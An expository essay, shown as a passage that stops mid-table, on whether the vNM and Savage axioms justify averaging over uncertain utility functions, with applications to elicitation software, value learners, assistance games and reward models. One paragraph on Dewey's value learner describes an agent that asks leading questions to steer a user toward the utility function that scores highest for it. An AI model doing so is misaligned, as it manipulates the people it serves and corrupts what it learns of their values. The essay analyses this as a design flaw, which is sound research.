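# Averaging over Uncertain Utility Functions: What the Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage Axioms Justify

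## What the axioms establish, and why an average of utility functions depends on the scale

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory is usually based on two theorems, one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from 1944 and one by Leonard Savage from 1954. Each theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

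An agent can also be unsure which utility function to act on. She may not know how a friend she is choosing for weighs comfort against cost, or how much an animal's suffering should count against a person's. One proposal is to treat this utility uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The agent gives each candidate utility function a credence (the probability that it is the right one), works out an option's expected utility under each candidate, and maximises the credence-weighted sum. Neither theorem justifies that sum as it stands, because each theorem gives one utility function for one set of preferences and leaves its unit of measurement open, and a sum over several utility functions depends on their units.

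### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (vNM) studied preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a given probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show why lotteries are useful. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. That order alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can take a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

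This reading of the number 3/4 presupposes that you judge lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem removes the presupposition by deriving it from four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
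- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance p of A, with C otherwise. This holds for every C and every p.

People have disputed all four axioms. Continuity seems to fail for someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for $10, but the same person would probably cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. The paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 is a harder case for independence. One ticket is drawn from a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The change is the same in both options, so the switch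 violates independence, and no utility function can represent the two choices together. People still disagree about whether the fault lies with those who switch or with the axiom.

For an agent who does satisfy the axioms, the result is exact. Take a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that contains every mixture of its members. The agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u assigns numbers to the outcomes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

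EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

The theorem's second clause is that the function u is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying u by any positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. In the holiday case, setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 3/4, while setting them at 1 and 5 puts Bangkok at 4. The second function is four times the first, plus one. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, every expected utility changes in the same way, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

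A transformation that preserves only the order of outcomes can change which option has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With utilities of 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, which rank the outcomes identically, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. A vNM utility function therefore represents more than the order of outcomes. It also represents the ratios of differences in utility, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on every permissible scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit,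 which still agree on which of two warmings was larger and by what factor.

### What Savage's theorem adds

In a lottery the probabilities are given, as they are for a gambler who trusts the roulette wheel. Savage's framework better fits decisions where they are not, such as a mountaineer's decision whether to attempt a summit. It has states of the world, which specify everything the agent is uncertain about and cannot control; consequences, which are what the agent cares about; and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. For example, the act of going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to the states with rain and a very comfortable stroll to the rest.

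In Savage's framework, an agent's preferences between acts reveal what she thinks is likely. If she prefers winning a prize when a coin lands heads to winning it when the coin lands tails, and the prize is worth the same to her either way, she must think heads more likely. Savage extended this idea to all events. From seven postulates about preferences between acts, he derived a probability function over states and a utility function over consequences, such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, but the utility function is again unique only up to a positive affine transformation. The utility function is also bounded, and *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (Molnar, 2017) includes this in its restatement of the theorem.

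Savage's framework requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody can perform. In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) give a small example with four consequences and eight states, which yields 65,536 acts, only three of them available. They add that the vNM assumption of a preference between any two lotteries is sometimes just as unrealistic.

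Savage's axioms therefore establish more about probability than von Neumann and Morgenstern's do, but nothing more about the unit of utility. His framework also contains a single utility function that applies in every state, so it has no obvious place for uncertainty about which utility function is right. One could make the candidate functions part of the states, but then one would have to explain what it means for a consequence to have the same utility in every state.

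### The combined value

Suppose an agent has several candidate utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of which satisfies the vNM theorem on its own account. Write pᵢ for her credence in the candidate uᵢ, and EUᵢ(a) for the expected utility of option a under that candidate. The combined value of the option is

V(a) = Σ pᵢ · EUᵢ(a)

The uniqueness clause allows a replacement for each candidate separately. Put kᵢuᵢ + cᵢ in place of uᵢ, with kᵢ positive. Each candidate still ranks all lotteries exactly as before, but the combined value becomes

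V′(a) = Σ pᵢkᵢ · EUᵢ(a) + Σ pᵢcᵢ

The last term contains no reference to a. As long as the credences are the same whichever option the agent takes, it adds an equal amount to every option and drops out of all comparisons. The multipliers stay in. With two candidates that rank a pair of options in opposite ways, the first favouring a and the second b, option a comes out ahead when

p₁k₁ · [EU₁(a) − EU₁(b)] > p₂k₂ · [EU₂(b) − EU₂(a)]

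Both brackets are positive, so a large enough k₁ ranks a above b, and a large enough k₂ ranks b above a. The ranking of two options is the same for every choice of multipliers only when no two candidates with positive credence rank them in opposite orders, and in those cases the sum isn't needed.

The formula also shows that a candidate's credence and multiplier affect the ranking only through their product. Doubling one candidate's multiplier therefore has the same effect as doubling the odds that this candidate is right. If an agent reports a credence of one half in each of two candidates, we can infer little about how she should rank options until she also specifies the candidates' relative scale.

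Scott Garrabrant gave an example in answer to *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, a question Chris_Leong (2019) posted on the forum LessWrong. In the example, two hypotheses are equally likely. Either a human life and a chicken's life have the same value, or a human life is worth a million times as much as a chicken's. Averaging the hypotheses requires expressing each in numbers, and there are two natural ways to do that.

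| Held fixed at 1 | Human life on the two hypotheses | Chicken life on the two hypotheses | Average human life in chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.000001 | about 2 |
| Chicken life | 1 and 1,000,000 | 1 and 1 | about 500,000 |

Someone who could save either one human or a thousand chickens would save the chickens on the first scale and the human on the second. Her credences are the same in both rows, and so are her preferences under each hypothesis. The second row multiplies one utility function by a million and leaves the other unchanged. By the product rule, this is equivalent to raising her credence that the human is worth more from 0.5 to 0.999999 in the first row.

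Chris_Leong had hoped to reduce uncertainty about utility functions to ordinary uncertainty. An agent who discovers that apples are twice as valuable as she thought could pretend that she had received twice as many apples. A commenter objected that twice as many apples are seldom twice as good. Chris_Leong replied that the number could be adjusted, so that if utility is proportional to the square root of the number of apples, she would pretend to have four times as many. That works, but a larger difficulty remains. "Twice as valuable" means twice as valuable relative to something whose value has not changed, and Garrabrant's two rows differ in what they hold fixed.

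Another participant, cousin_it, suggested asking how much money one would pay to save a human life on each hypothesis. Garrabrant answered that this only fixes the scale by the dollar, and one could just as well fix it by the chicken. But cousin_it replied that the real measure was his own effort, and ultimately his own pleasure and pain, which differ in kind from a number of dead chickens. He has a point, since the two hypotheses differ on the value of a chicken but may not differ on the value of the agent's own effort. Still, it is a further claim that an hour of effort has the same value on both. One could equally suppose that on the second hypothesis human life keeps its value and everything else, including effort, loses value, because either description gives the same preferences on each hypothesis.

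### Why uncertainty about facts escapes the difficulty

Averages over unknown quantities are routine elsewhere, and Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, uses the same figures to compare a case where averaging works with one where it fails. In the first case, an agent has one utility function, which measures pleasure by the number of neurons firing per second in certain regions of the brain. She can create either one happy human for a minute or two happy elephants. She knows that the human counts for 1. She has studied elephants less, and thinks the pair is equally likely to count for 1/2 or for 2. The expected utility of the elephants is 1.25, so she should create them. Converting everything to elephant units doesn't change this, provided she keeps track of how large a unit is in each case, because neurons firing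 per second are the same quantity whatever she learns about elephants.

Now suppose the agent knows all about the brains but is unsure how to value them. Under one utility function, the human counts for 1 and the pair of elephants for 1/2. Under the other, the human counts for 1 and the pair for 2. With equal credences, the averages are again 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human. But she can multiply the first function by 1,000 without changing any preference it represents, and the averages become 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. The two functions have no common unit, comparable to neurons per second, that would fix their relative scale.

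The same problem arises outside ethics and questions about animals, when a person is unsure which of two ordinary vNM utility functions describes her own tastes. The following case adapts an example by AlexMennen, which Tomasik quotes. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam is either twice or ten times as strong as her preference for Bangkok over Amsterdam, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half. She must choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of Cardiff and an 80% chance of Amsterdam. If she sets Amsterdam at 0 and Bangkok at 1, Cardiff is worth 2 or 10, and the lottery is better, with an average expected utility of 1.2 against 1 for Bangkok. If she sets Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is worth 0.5 or 0.1, and Bangkok is better, with an average of 0.3 against 0.2 for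 the lottery.

### Comparing units and comparing levels

The sum lacks a common scale, meaning a choice of unit for every candidate utility function that makes differences on one comparable with differences on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define this kind of comparability precisely in *Moral Uncertainty*. They write about moral theories and "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, but the definition also applies to utility functions. Two theories are unit-comparable when it is meaningful to say that the difference in choiceworthiness between options A and B on the first theory is k times the difference between C and D on the second. They are level-comparable when it is meaningful to say that one option's choiceworthiness on the first theory is higher than, equal to or lower than another option's on the second. Theories can have either kind of comparability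 without the other.

The constants cᵢ shift the levels of the utility functions, and the multipliers kᵢ change their units. When the credences are fixed, combining the functions requires only a common unit. Someone who can say that a human death is as great a loss on one hypothesis as on the other can therefore form the sum, even if she has no idea whether the world as a whole is better on the first hypothesis or the second.

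Constants added to the utility functions can be ignored only if the credences are the same whichever option is chosen. Suppose a woman is thinking of moving to the country, and moving would affect which tastes she ends up with. Her credence that the quiet-loving utility function will be the right one is 0.9 if she moves and 0.5 if she stays. Adding 10 to that function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it adds 9 to the value of moving and only 5 to the value of staying. She therefore has to compare levels of utility, such as whether a quiet-loving person in the country is better off than a city-loving person in town.

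Preferences within a candidate cannot supply either comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates this with two people who share the holiday ranking, including the chance of 3/4. One may find Cardiff a dream come true while the other finds it the best of a bad lot, yet they could agree about every lottery. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility explains that Alice's utilities are based on Alice's preferences and Bob's on Bob's, and no preferences connect the two. The same problem arises within one agent who is uncertain between two candidate utility functions.

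### The scale, the credences and the sum

An agent who wants to use the combined value must therefore say where her common scale comes from. She might stipulate it when she writes down the candidates, derive it from further preferences that compare outcomes across candidates, or set it by a rule. Tomasik doubts that any answer is right. Rather than average across moral views, he prefers to imagine a parliament in his head whose factions bargain over how to divide resources. But his rescaling argument shows only that the candidates' own preferences leave the scale open, and something else might fix it. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends averaging only where all the moral views have vNM-like scales that are comparable with each other.

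The product rule also makes it hard to derive the credences from preferences. Savage could do so because a prize was worth the same to the agent in every state. When the states are themselves candidate utility functions, a strong preference for betting on one of them may mean that she thinks it likely, or that the prize is worth more if it is right. A credence of 1/2 with one candidate's unit doubled yields the same choices as a credence of 2/3 with the units unchanged. Even in the ordinary case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the probabilities derived from an agent's preferences may not be her actual beliefs. One can avoid the problem by taking the credences from evidence or argument, as von Neumann and Morgenstern took theirs from the lottery, but then the theorem does not supply them.

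Even if the agent has a scale she trusts and credences she can defend, it does not follow that she should maximise the credence-weighted sum of the scores. Suppose two candidate utility functions are equally likely. A risky option scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, while a safer option scores 4 on both. The weighted sum favours the risky option by 5 to 4. A cautious agent might instead average the square roots of the scores, which favours the safer option by 2 to about 1.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected utility theory allows this sort of caution, because an outcome twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility.

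The cautious rule depends on the candidates' levels as well as their units, since adding 10 to every score on one candidate can reverse the rule's ranking of options. It also violates the independence axiom. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first candidate and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 and 10. The agent is indifferent between them, yet strictly prefers to toss a coin for which to take, because the toss has an expected score of 5 on both candidates. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the toss and either option. An agent who accepts the axiom for her overall ranking therefore has a reason to reject the cautious rule, but the axiom alone doesn't require her to use the sum. If her overall ranking satisfies all four vNM axioms, it has a utility function of its own, but the theorem doesn't connect that function with the candidates she started from. That connection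 needs a further premise, for instance that she should follow the candidates wherever they all agree.

The other traditional argument for maximising an expectation is also of little help here. Over a long run of independent gambles, an agent's average gain will very probably be close to the expected value of a single gamble. Roulette spins are independent, and many small decisions under factual uncertainty are approximately independent. But if a chicken's life is worth as much as a human's, that is true in every decision, so the error of an agent who guessed wrong will not even out over further choices.

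## Software that acts for a user whose utility function it does not know

A program that advises people on decisions needs the probability of each outcome and its utility to the user. It can often reuse the probabilities from one user to the next, but not the utilities. PANDA, a project at Stanford, advised pregnant women on which prenatal tests to take. Some tests can cause a miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that against the birth of a child with a serious disease. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) used a simplified version of this decision, with one disease, two tests and 22 possible outcomes.

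Elicitation means finding out a person's utility function by asking her questions. The standard question is the one from the holiday example: what chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, is exactly as good as this outcome? A woman would have to answer this about twenty times, for outcomes that few people have thought about in terms of exact chances. In practice, the program has to give advice before it knows her utility function.

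### Models with many candidate functions

Chajewska and colleagues started from a database of utility functions supplied by other women. Their method groups similar functions into clusters and places a new user in a cluster by asking easier, yes-or-no questions, such as whether she prefers one outcome to another. The program then advises her as if she had the cluster's representative function. It picks as representative the function that minimizes the total expected utility the women in the cluster would lose by following advice based on it instead of on their own functions.

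That total adds up losses from different women's utility functions, so it depends on their units, as the combined value does. Chajewska and colleagues therefore set every function to 1 for the birth of a healthy baby after a healthy and fully informed pregnancy, and to 0 for the woman's death. They grant that the worst outcome in a set need not have the same value for every person, but explain that death is commonly included because it is presumed to be "equally abysmal for everyone".

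A program can also give each candidate utility function a probability. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes this Bayesian approach, in which an option's combined value is its average utility over the distribution. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr also used such a distribution to choose questions. Their program asks the user the single question whose answer has the greatest expected value for the decision, and updates the probabilities after each reply. Any error in the relative units of the candidate functions therefore affects both the advice and the choice of questions.

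The idea is older in economics, where the decision maker is usually uncertain about her own utility function. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, returned to a model they first published in 1975, in which people learn their own tastes from experience. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, illustrates it with a woman buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose her favourite food has utility 1, her least favourite 0 and an apple 0.6, and she thinks a banana is equally likely to match her favourite or her least favourite. For a single lunch she should buy the apple, because the banana's expected utility is only 0.5. If she has two lunches to buy, she should try the banana first. On the second day she can buy another banana if she liked it or an apple if she didn't, which has an expected utility of 0.8. Her expected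 total is then 1.3, compared with 1.2 for two apples.

The scale causes little trouble here because the candidate utility functions differ only about the banana. We can naturally hold the utilities of the familiar foods fixed, and could even describe the case as factual uncertainty about how a banana tastes. The same applies to Erdem and Keane's study of 3,000 American households' purchases of laundry detergent, which Houlding reviews. A model of shoppers who try unfamiliar brands to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than a model of shoppers who buy whatever seems best now. Those shoppers were unsure how well a detergent cleaned, but they probably knew how much they valued clean clothes.

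### Boutilier's conditions and the argument for the sum

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) asked when the axioms of decision theory support choosing by expected utility averaged over the user's possible utility functions. This average is called expected expected utility. Boutilier observed that the resulting decisions depend on exactly how each utility function is represented, and looked for conditions under which they are sensible.

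His answer, as Houlding sets it out, is a condition called extremum equivalence. It has two parts:

- Every candidate function has the same best outcome, b, and the same worst outcome, w.
- Every candidate assigns the same number to b and the same number to w, for example 1 and 0.

The first part restricts what the user might prefer. The second restricts only how the programmer writes the functions down, because once the candidates agree on b and w, positive affine transformations can always bring them to 1 and 0. Boutilier then treats the decision as a compound gamble, with one stage that settles which utility function is right and another that settles the outcome. The argument runs as follows, for any outcome o:

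1. By continuity, candidate i has some probability qᵢ at which o is exactly as good as a lottery with a chance qᵢ of b and 1 − qᵢ of w. On the scale from 0 to 1, qᵢ is the utility of o under that candidate.
2. The program has credence pᵢ in candidate i. It treats o as a gamble that has a chance pᵢ of being worth the lottery in step 1.
3. By independence, it can replace o with that lottery in each branch of the gamble.
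4. Every branch now contains only b and w. Multiplying the chances along each branch and adding them up gives a total chance of b equal to Σ pᵢqᵢ.
5. All the candidates prefer a higher chance of b to a lower one, so the program should rank outcomes by Σ pᵢqᵢ.

The same steps apply to an option with several possible outcomes, and they give its combined value with every function scaled from 0 to 1. If two candidate functions are equally likely and assign an outcome values of 0.1 and 0.8, the outcome is worth a 45% chance of b.

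The difficulty is in step 4, which adds the chance of b in the branch where candidate 1 is right to the chance of b in the branch where candidate 2 is right, as if b were the same prize in both. The physical outcome is the same, but the branches differ in how much it matters to get b rather than w. The prizes in a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery are outcomes, whereas this gamble is a mixed prospect, a lottery in which each prize is a pair consisting of the candidate utility function that is right and the outcome that occurs. The candidates' own preferences include no comparison between b under one function and b under another.

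We can see exactly what is missing by supposing that the program does have preferences between all mixed prospects. Suppose these preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and agree with each candidate whenever that candidate is certain to be right. Then they give each pair a utility of the form wᵢ + gᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is the value of the worst outcome under candidate i and gᵢ is the gap between worst and best. The value of an option is

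Σ pᵢwᵢ + Σ pᵢgᵢqᵢ

The first sum is the same for every option as long as the credences don't depend on the option. The second ranks options as Boutilier's sum does if the gap in utility between the worst and best outcomes is the same under every candidate function, and generally not otherwise. The best outcome itself can be better under one candidate than under another. None of the four vNM axioms implies that the gaps are equal, and setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 in every function assumes it without argument.

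### A case where the gaps differ

Suppose a program books travel for a user who has a meeting in another city. A night coach will certainly get her to the meeting, but exhausted. An evening flight with a tight connection gives a 50% chance that she arrives rested and a 50% chance that she misses the meeting. The program assigns a probability of 50% to her caring about the meeting. Whether or not she cares, arriving rested is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and missing the meeting is the worst, with a utility of 0. If she doesn't care, taking the coach is barely better for her than missing the meeting, and has a utility of 0.1. If she does care, it has a utility of 0.8.

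| | Night coach | Tight connection |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if she doesn't care about the meeting | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility if she cares | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal gaps | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Average if the gap is ten times as large when she cares | 4.05 | 2.75 |

Boutilier's rule books the flight. But missing a meeting surely makes more difference to someone who cares about it than to someone who doesn't. If it makes ten times the difference, the program should book the coach, and even a difference more than a third larger is enough to change the booking. Both candidate utility functions satisfy the vNM axioms and the condition on best and worst outcomes, so neither requirement rules out the booking that seems wrong.

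If we add death to the list of outcomes, as Chajewska and colleagues did, the result depends on an outcome that neither booking would bring about. With death at 0 and arriving rested at 1, missing the meeting might be at 0.99 if the user doesn't care about it and 0.90 if she does. Her preferences between the original outcomes are unchanged, so the coach is now at 0.991 or 0.98 and the flight at 0.995 or 0.95. The averages are 0.9855 for the coach and 0.9725 for the flight, so the program books the coach.

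The new scale assumes that the gap between arriving rested and dying is the same whether or not she cares about the meeting. That is more plausible than assuming the same about the gap between arriving rested and missing the meeting. I expect many people would accept it for a single user, though less readily when comparing different people. The new scale also makes the advice depend on her attitude to very small chances of death. If missing a meeting she doesn't care about has a utility of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the gap between missing it and arriving rested doubles.

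Recent elicitation methods keep the convention of fixed endpoints. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) considers utility functions that never decrease over a range of values and sets them to 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. These functions all have the same best and worst points, so the first part of Boutilier's condition holds automatically. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) likewise assumes one true, normalised function. Its method has the user choose between pairs of gambles, selected to shrink the set of candidates as fast as possible, eventually to one. The convention is harmless when the aim is to identify a single function, because that function ranks gambles the same way on any scale, but it matters when a program has to average over the candidates it hasn't yet ruled out.

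Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* uses a rule that needs no credences over utility functions, but the rule has the same problem as averaging because it also compares losses across candidates. For each option, the program finds the candidate under which the option falls furthest short of the best available one, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With equal gaps, the coach's largest shortfall is 0.4 and the flight's is 0.3, so the program books the flight. If the gap is ten times as large when the user cares, the flight's largest shortfall becomes 3 and the program books the coach.

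### Asking for the comparison directly

Houlding thinks that extremum equivalence is too strong for many decisions. The woman at lunch may prefer apples under one candidate function and bananas under another, and if those are the only outcomes, the candidates share no best or worst outcome. One could add her favourite and least favourite foods to the list, but that again assumes that the gap between them is the same under every candidate. Houlding also objects that strength of preference may vary even when the best and worst outcomes are the same. Boutilier's condition allows some of this variation, since the candidates can place a third outcome at different points between the extremes, but it doesn't let the distance between the extremes vary.

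Houlding instead elicits preferences between pairs, each made up of a candidate utility function and an outcome. The agent picks the best and worst pairs, then places every other pair between them using the usual question about chances. In the travel case, suppose arriving rested when she cares is the best pair, at 1, and missing the meeting when she cares is the worst, at 0. She might put arriving rested when she doesn't care at 0.95 and missing the meeting when she doesn't care at 0.85. The gap between the two outcomes is then 1 if she cares and 0.1 if she doesn't, so the ratio of ten comes from her answers rather than from a convention.

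Such answers define a common scale only if they are consistent with one another. Suppose three pairs have utilities x, y and z, from highest to lowest. The agent should be indifferent between the pair with utility y and a gamble that gives the pair with utility x with probability (y − z)/(x − z) and the pair with utility z otherwise. (Houlding's definition gives the probability as y/x, which is correct only if z is 0.) Houlding also offers a theorem that, under the ordinary axioms, maximising the average is the only correct rule, but its proof treats the candidates' utilities as prizes and assumes that the functions already share a scale.

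The questions are also strange, because nobody can choose whether to care about a meeting. The agent has to state preferences about gambles she could never play, which Houlding concedes is "far from trivial". He points out that ordinary completeness already requires some hypothetical choices. An agent who finds choices between these gambles meaningless can refuse to extend completeness to them, but then she may have no complete ranking of her options.

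The woman in the fruit shop is unsure of her own tastes, so the preferences between pairs can at least be hers. The traveller, however, may know whether she cares about the meeting, and only the program is uncertain. The program has no preferences until somebody supplies them, so either its designer has to compare the two possible users, or the program has to ask the traveller instead of averaging.

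### Value learners and assistance games

Work on advanced AI has used the same sum for machines that are supposed to learn what people want. In *Learning What to Value*, from 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed replacing an agent that maximises a reward signal with one that is uncertain between many possible utility functions. Dewey called it a value learner. It considers each possible future history h of its actions and observations, and scores an action a by

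Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

The inner sum is the combined value of the history, weighted by the agent's credences given everything it would have observed by the end of that history. Evidence changes the credences P(U | h) but not the units of the utility functions, so the designer fixes the scale by writing down the set of functions.

The functions' zero points matter here only if the agent's actions can change its expected credences, as the move to the country would have done. If the right function is already settled and the agent's actions can't affect it, a coherent agent expects its future credence in each function to equal its present credence on average, whatever it does. But if the designer has the agent treat the user's answer to a leading question as evidence, without correcting for how the agent asked it, the agent can raise its expected credence in whichever function gives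 it the highest numbers. Adding a positive constant to a function then makes steering the user towards that function more attractive.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan turned the learning problem into a game in their 2016 paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now often call such games assistance games. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ, learns about θ from what the human does, and tries to maximise the expected reward. The formula that connects θ to the reward also sets the reward's scale for each value of θ.

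This is easy to check in their office supplies example, where the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1, so the two values add up to 1. Suppose the robot has to act when it thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. It could instead express the same two sets of preferences with a staple always worth 1, or with a paperclip always worth 1.

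| Held fixed at 1 | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two values | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Value of a staple | 410 | 278 | 90 |
| Value of a paperclip | 90 | 278 | 410 |

The robot makes some of each on the first scale, only paperclips on the second and only staples on the third, even though all three scales describe the same preferences, as with the human and the chicken. Making 50 of each seems sensible, perhaps because the problem is symmetrical between paperclips and staples, but that reason comes from outside the axioms, and most real decisions lack such symmetry. The scales agree once the robot has learned enough. In the game, the human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. If she makes two paperclips and the robot therefore rules out 0.1, it makes paperclips on every scale.

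### Reward models fitted to comparisons

In current practice a machine usually learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of its outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, from 2017. They assumed that people choose with some noise, and that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends on the difference between their rewards:

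P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

A difference of 0 means the person is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 means she chooses A about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The formula therefore appears to fix the unit, since with all the rewards doubled it would predict more consistent choices than those in the data.

The unit comes from the assumption about noise. One could multiply the reward difference in the formula by any positive number β, which stands for how reliably the person picks what she prefers. The data would then determine only the product of β and the reward difference. A person with β = 2 and a reward difference of 1 makes the same choices as a person with β = 1 and a difference of 2. Setting β to 1 for everyone means assuming that people are equally reliable when the stakes are equal.

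How consistently people choose one option over another seems a doubtful measure of how much the choice matters. Most people would choose two dollars over one nearly every time, which implies a large difference in reward, but would hesitate for weeks between two careers. The formula would assign the careers nearly equal rewards, although the choice between them may matter far more than a dollar. A program that averages reward functions in these units gives extra weight to the candidates under which the choices are easy.

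Christiano and colleagues averaged over several reward models, but not in these units. They fitted each model to a different random resample of the same comparisons, normalised each one separately and then took the mean. Normalising replaces the unit set by the noise with one set by the spread of the rewards. The choice of unit makes little difference for outputs that resemble the training examples, because models trained on resamples of the same data will agree about most of them. The models are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar outputs, where the comparisons give the least guidance, and there the relative units can determine which output gets the highest average reward.

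## Savage's theorem with utility functions as the states

Savage derived an agent's probabilities from her preferences. If "u₁ is the right utility function" can count as a state of the world, as "it will rain" does, his theorem might both supply her credences in the candidate functions and justify the credence-weighted sum. Nobody would then have to fix the candidates' units by convention, as Boutilier did when he scaled every function to run from 0 to 1.

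Suppose a host orders dinner before her guest arrives. He either loves chilli or hates it, and she gives each possibility a credence of one half. She can order him a chilli dish or a mild curry, or leave the waiter an instruction, such as to ask the guest and bring chilli only if he loves it. Savage's acts include all such instructions, because the guest's true utility function is now part of the state.

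Savage's postulates imply that there are infinitely many states and that each has probability 0. "He loves chilli" therefore has to be an event, meaning a set of states. We can add a spinning pointer that has no effect on the dinner, and let each state specify both which function is right and where the pointer stops.

### Testing the seven postulates

P1 requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive over all acts, including a perverse instruction to bring chilli only if the guest hates it. Under P2, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequence in some event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what that consequence is. A combined value satisfies both postulates whatever the multipliers, because it is a sum with a separate term for each candidate.

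P5 requires the agent to prefer at least one consequence to another. She would violate it if, for example, she were evenly divided between a utility function and its exact opposite. P6 requires that, when she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so improbable that changing either act on any one of them would not reverse the preference. The pointer makes such a division possible.

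P3 requires the host to rank consequences the same way in every event that is not null. An event is null if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that event, as she would be if she thought it impossible. She prefers chilli given that the guest loves it and the mild curry given that he hates it, so she violates P3 if she prefers either dish overall. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) compares P3 to a rule that a society may prefer one thing to another only if every member does. Here, the candidate utility functions are almost literally the members.

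P7 requires that if an agent prefers an act f to getting each possible consequence of an act g for certain, she does not prefer g to f. Suppose the restaurant also serves omelettes. On either candidate utility function, the guest's favourite dish scores 1, the dish he hates scores 0 and an omelette scores 0.6. The host prefers the omelette to chilli for certain and to curry for certain, which each average 0.5. But she likes the omelette less than having the waiter bring whichever dish the guest loves, which scores 1. Her preferences violate P7, though there is nothing wrong with them.

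Savage defines which of two events an agent thinks more likely by which one the agent would rather bet on. P4 requires this preference to be the same whatever the prize. Baccelli's counterexample has two utility functions for money, each with probability 0.5. One is proportional to the number of dollars and the other to its square root. The agent chooses between two bets with the same prize. One bet pays only if the first function is right and the pointer stops in a particular fifth of its dial, which has probability 0.1. The other pays if the second function is right, which has probability 0.5.

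| Prize | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| $9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

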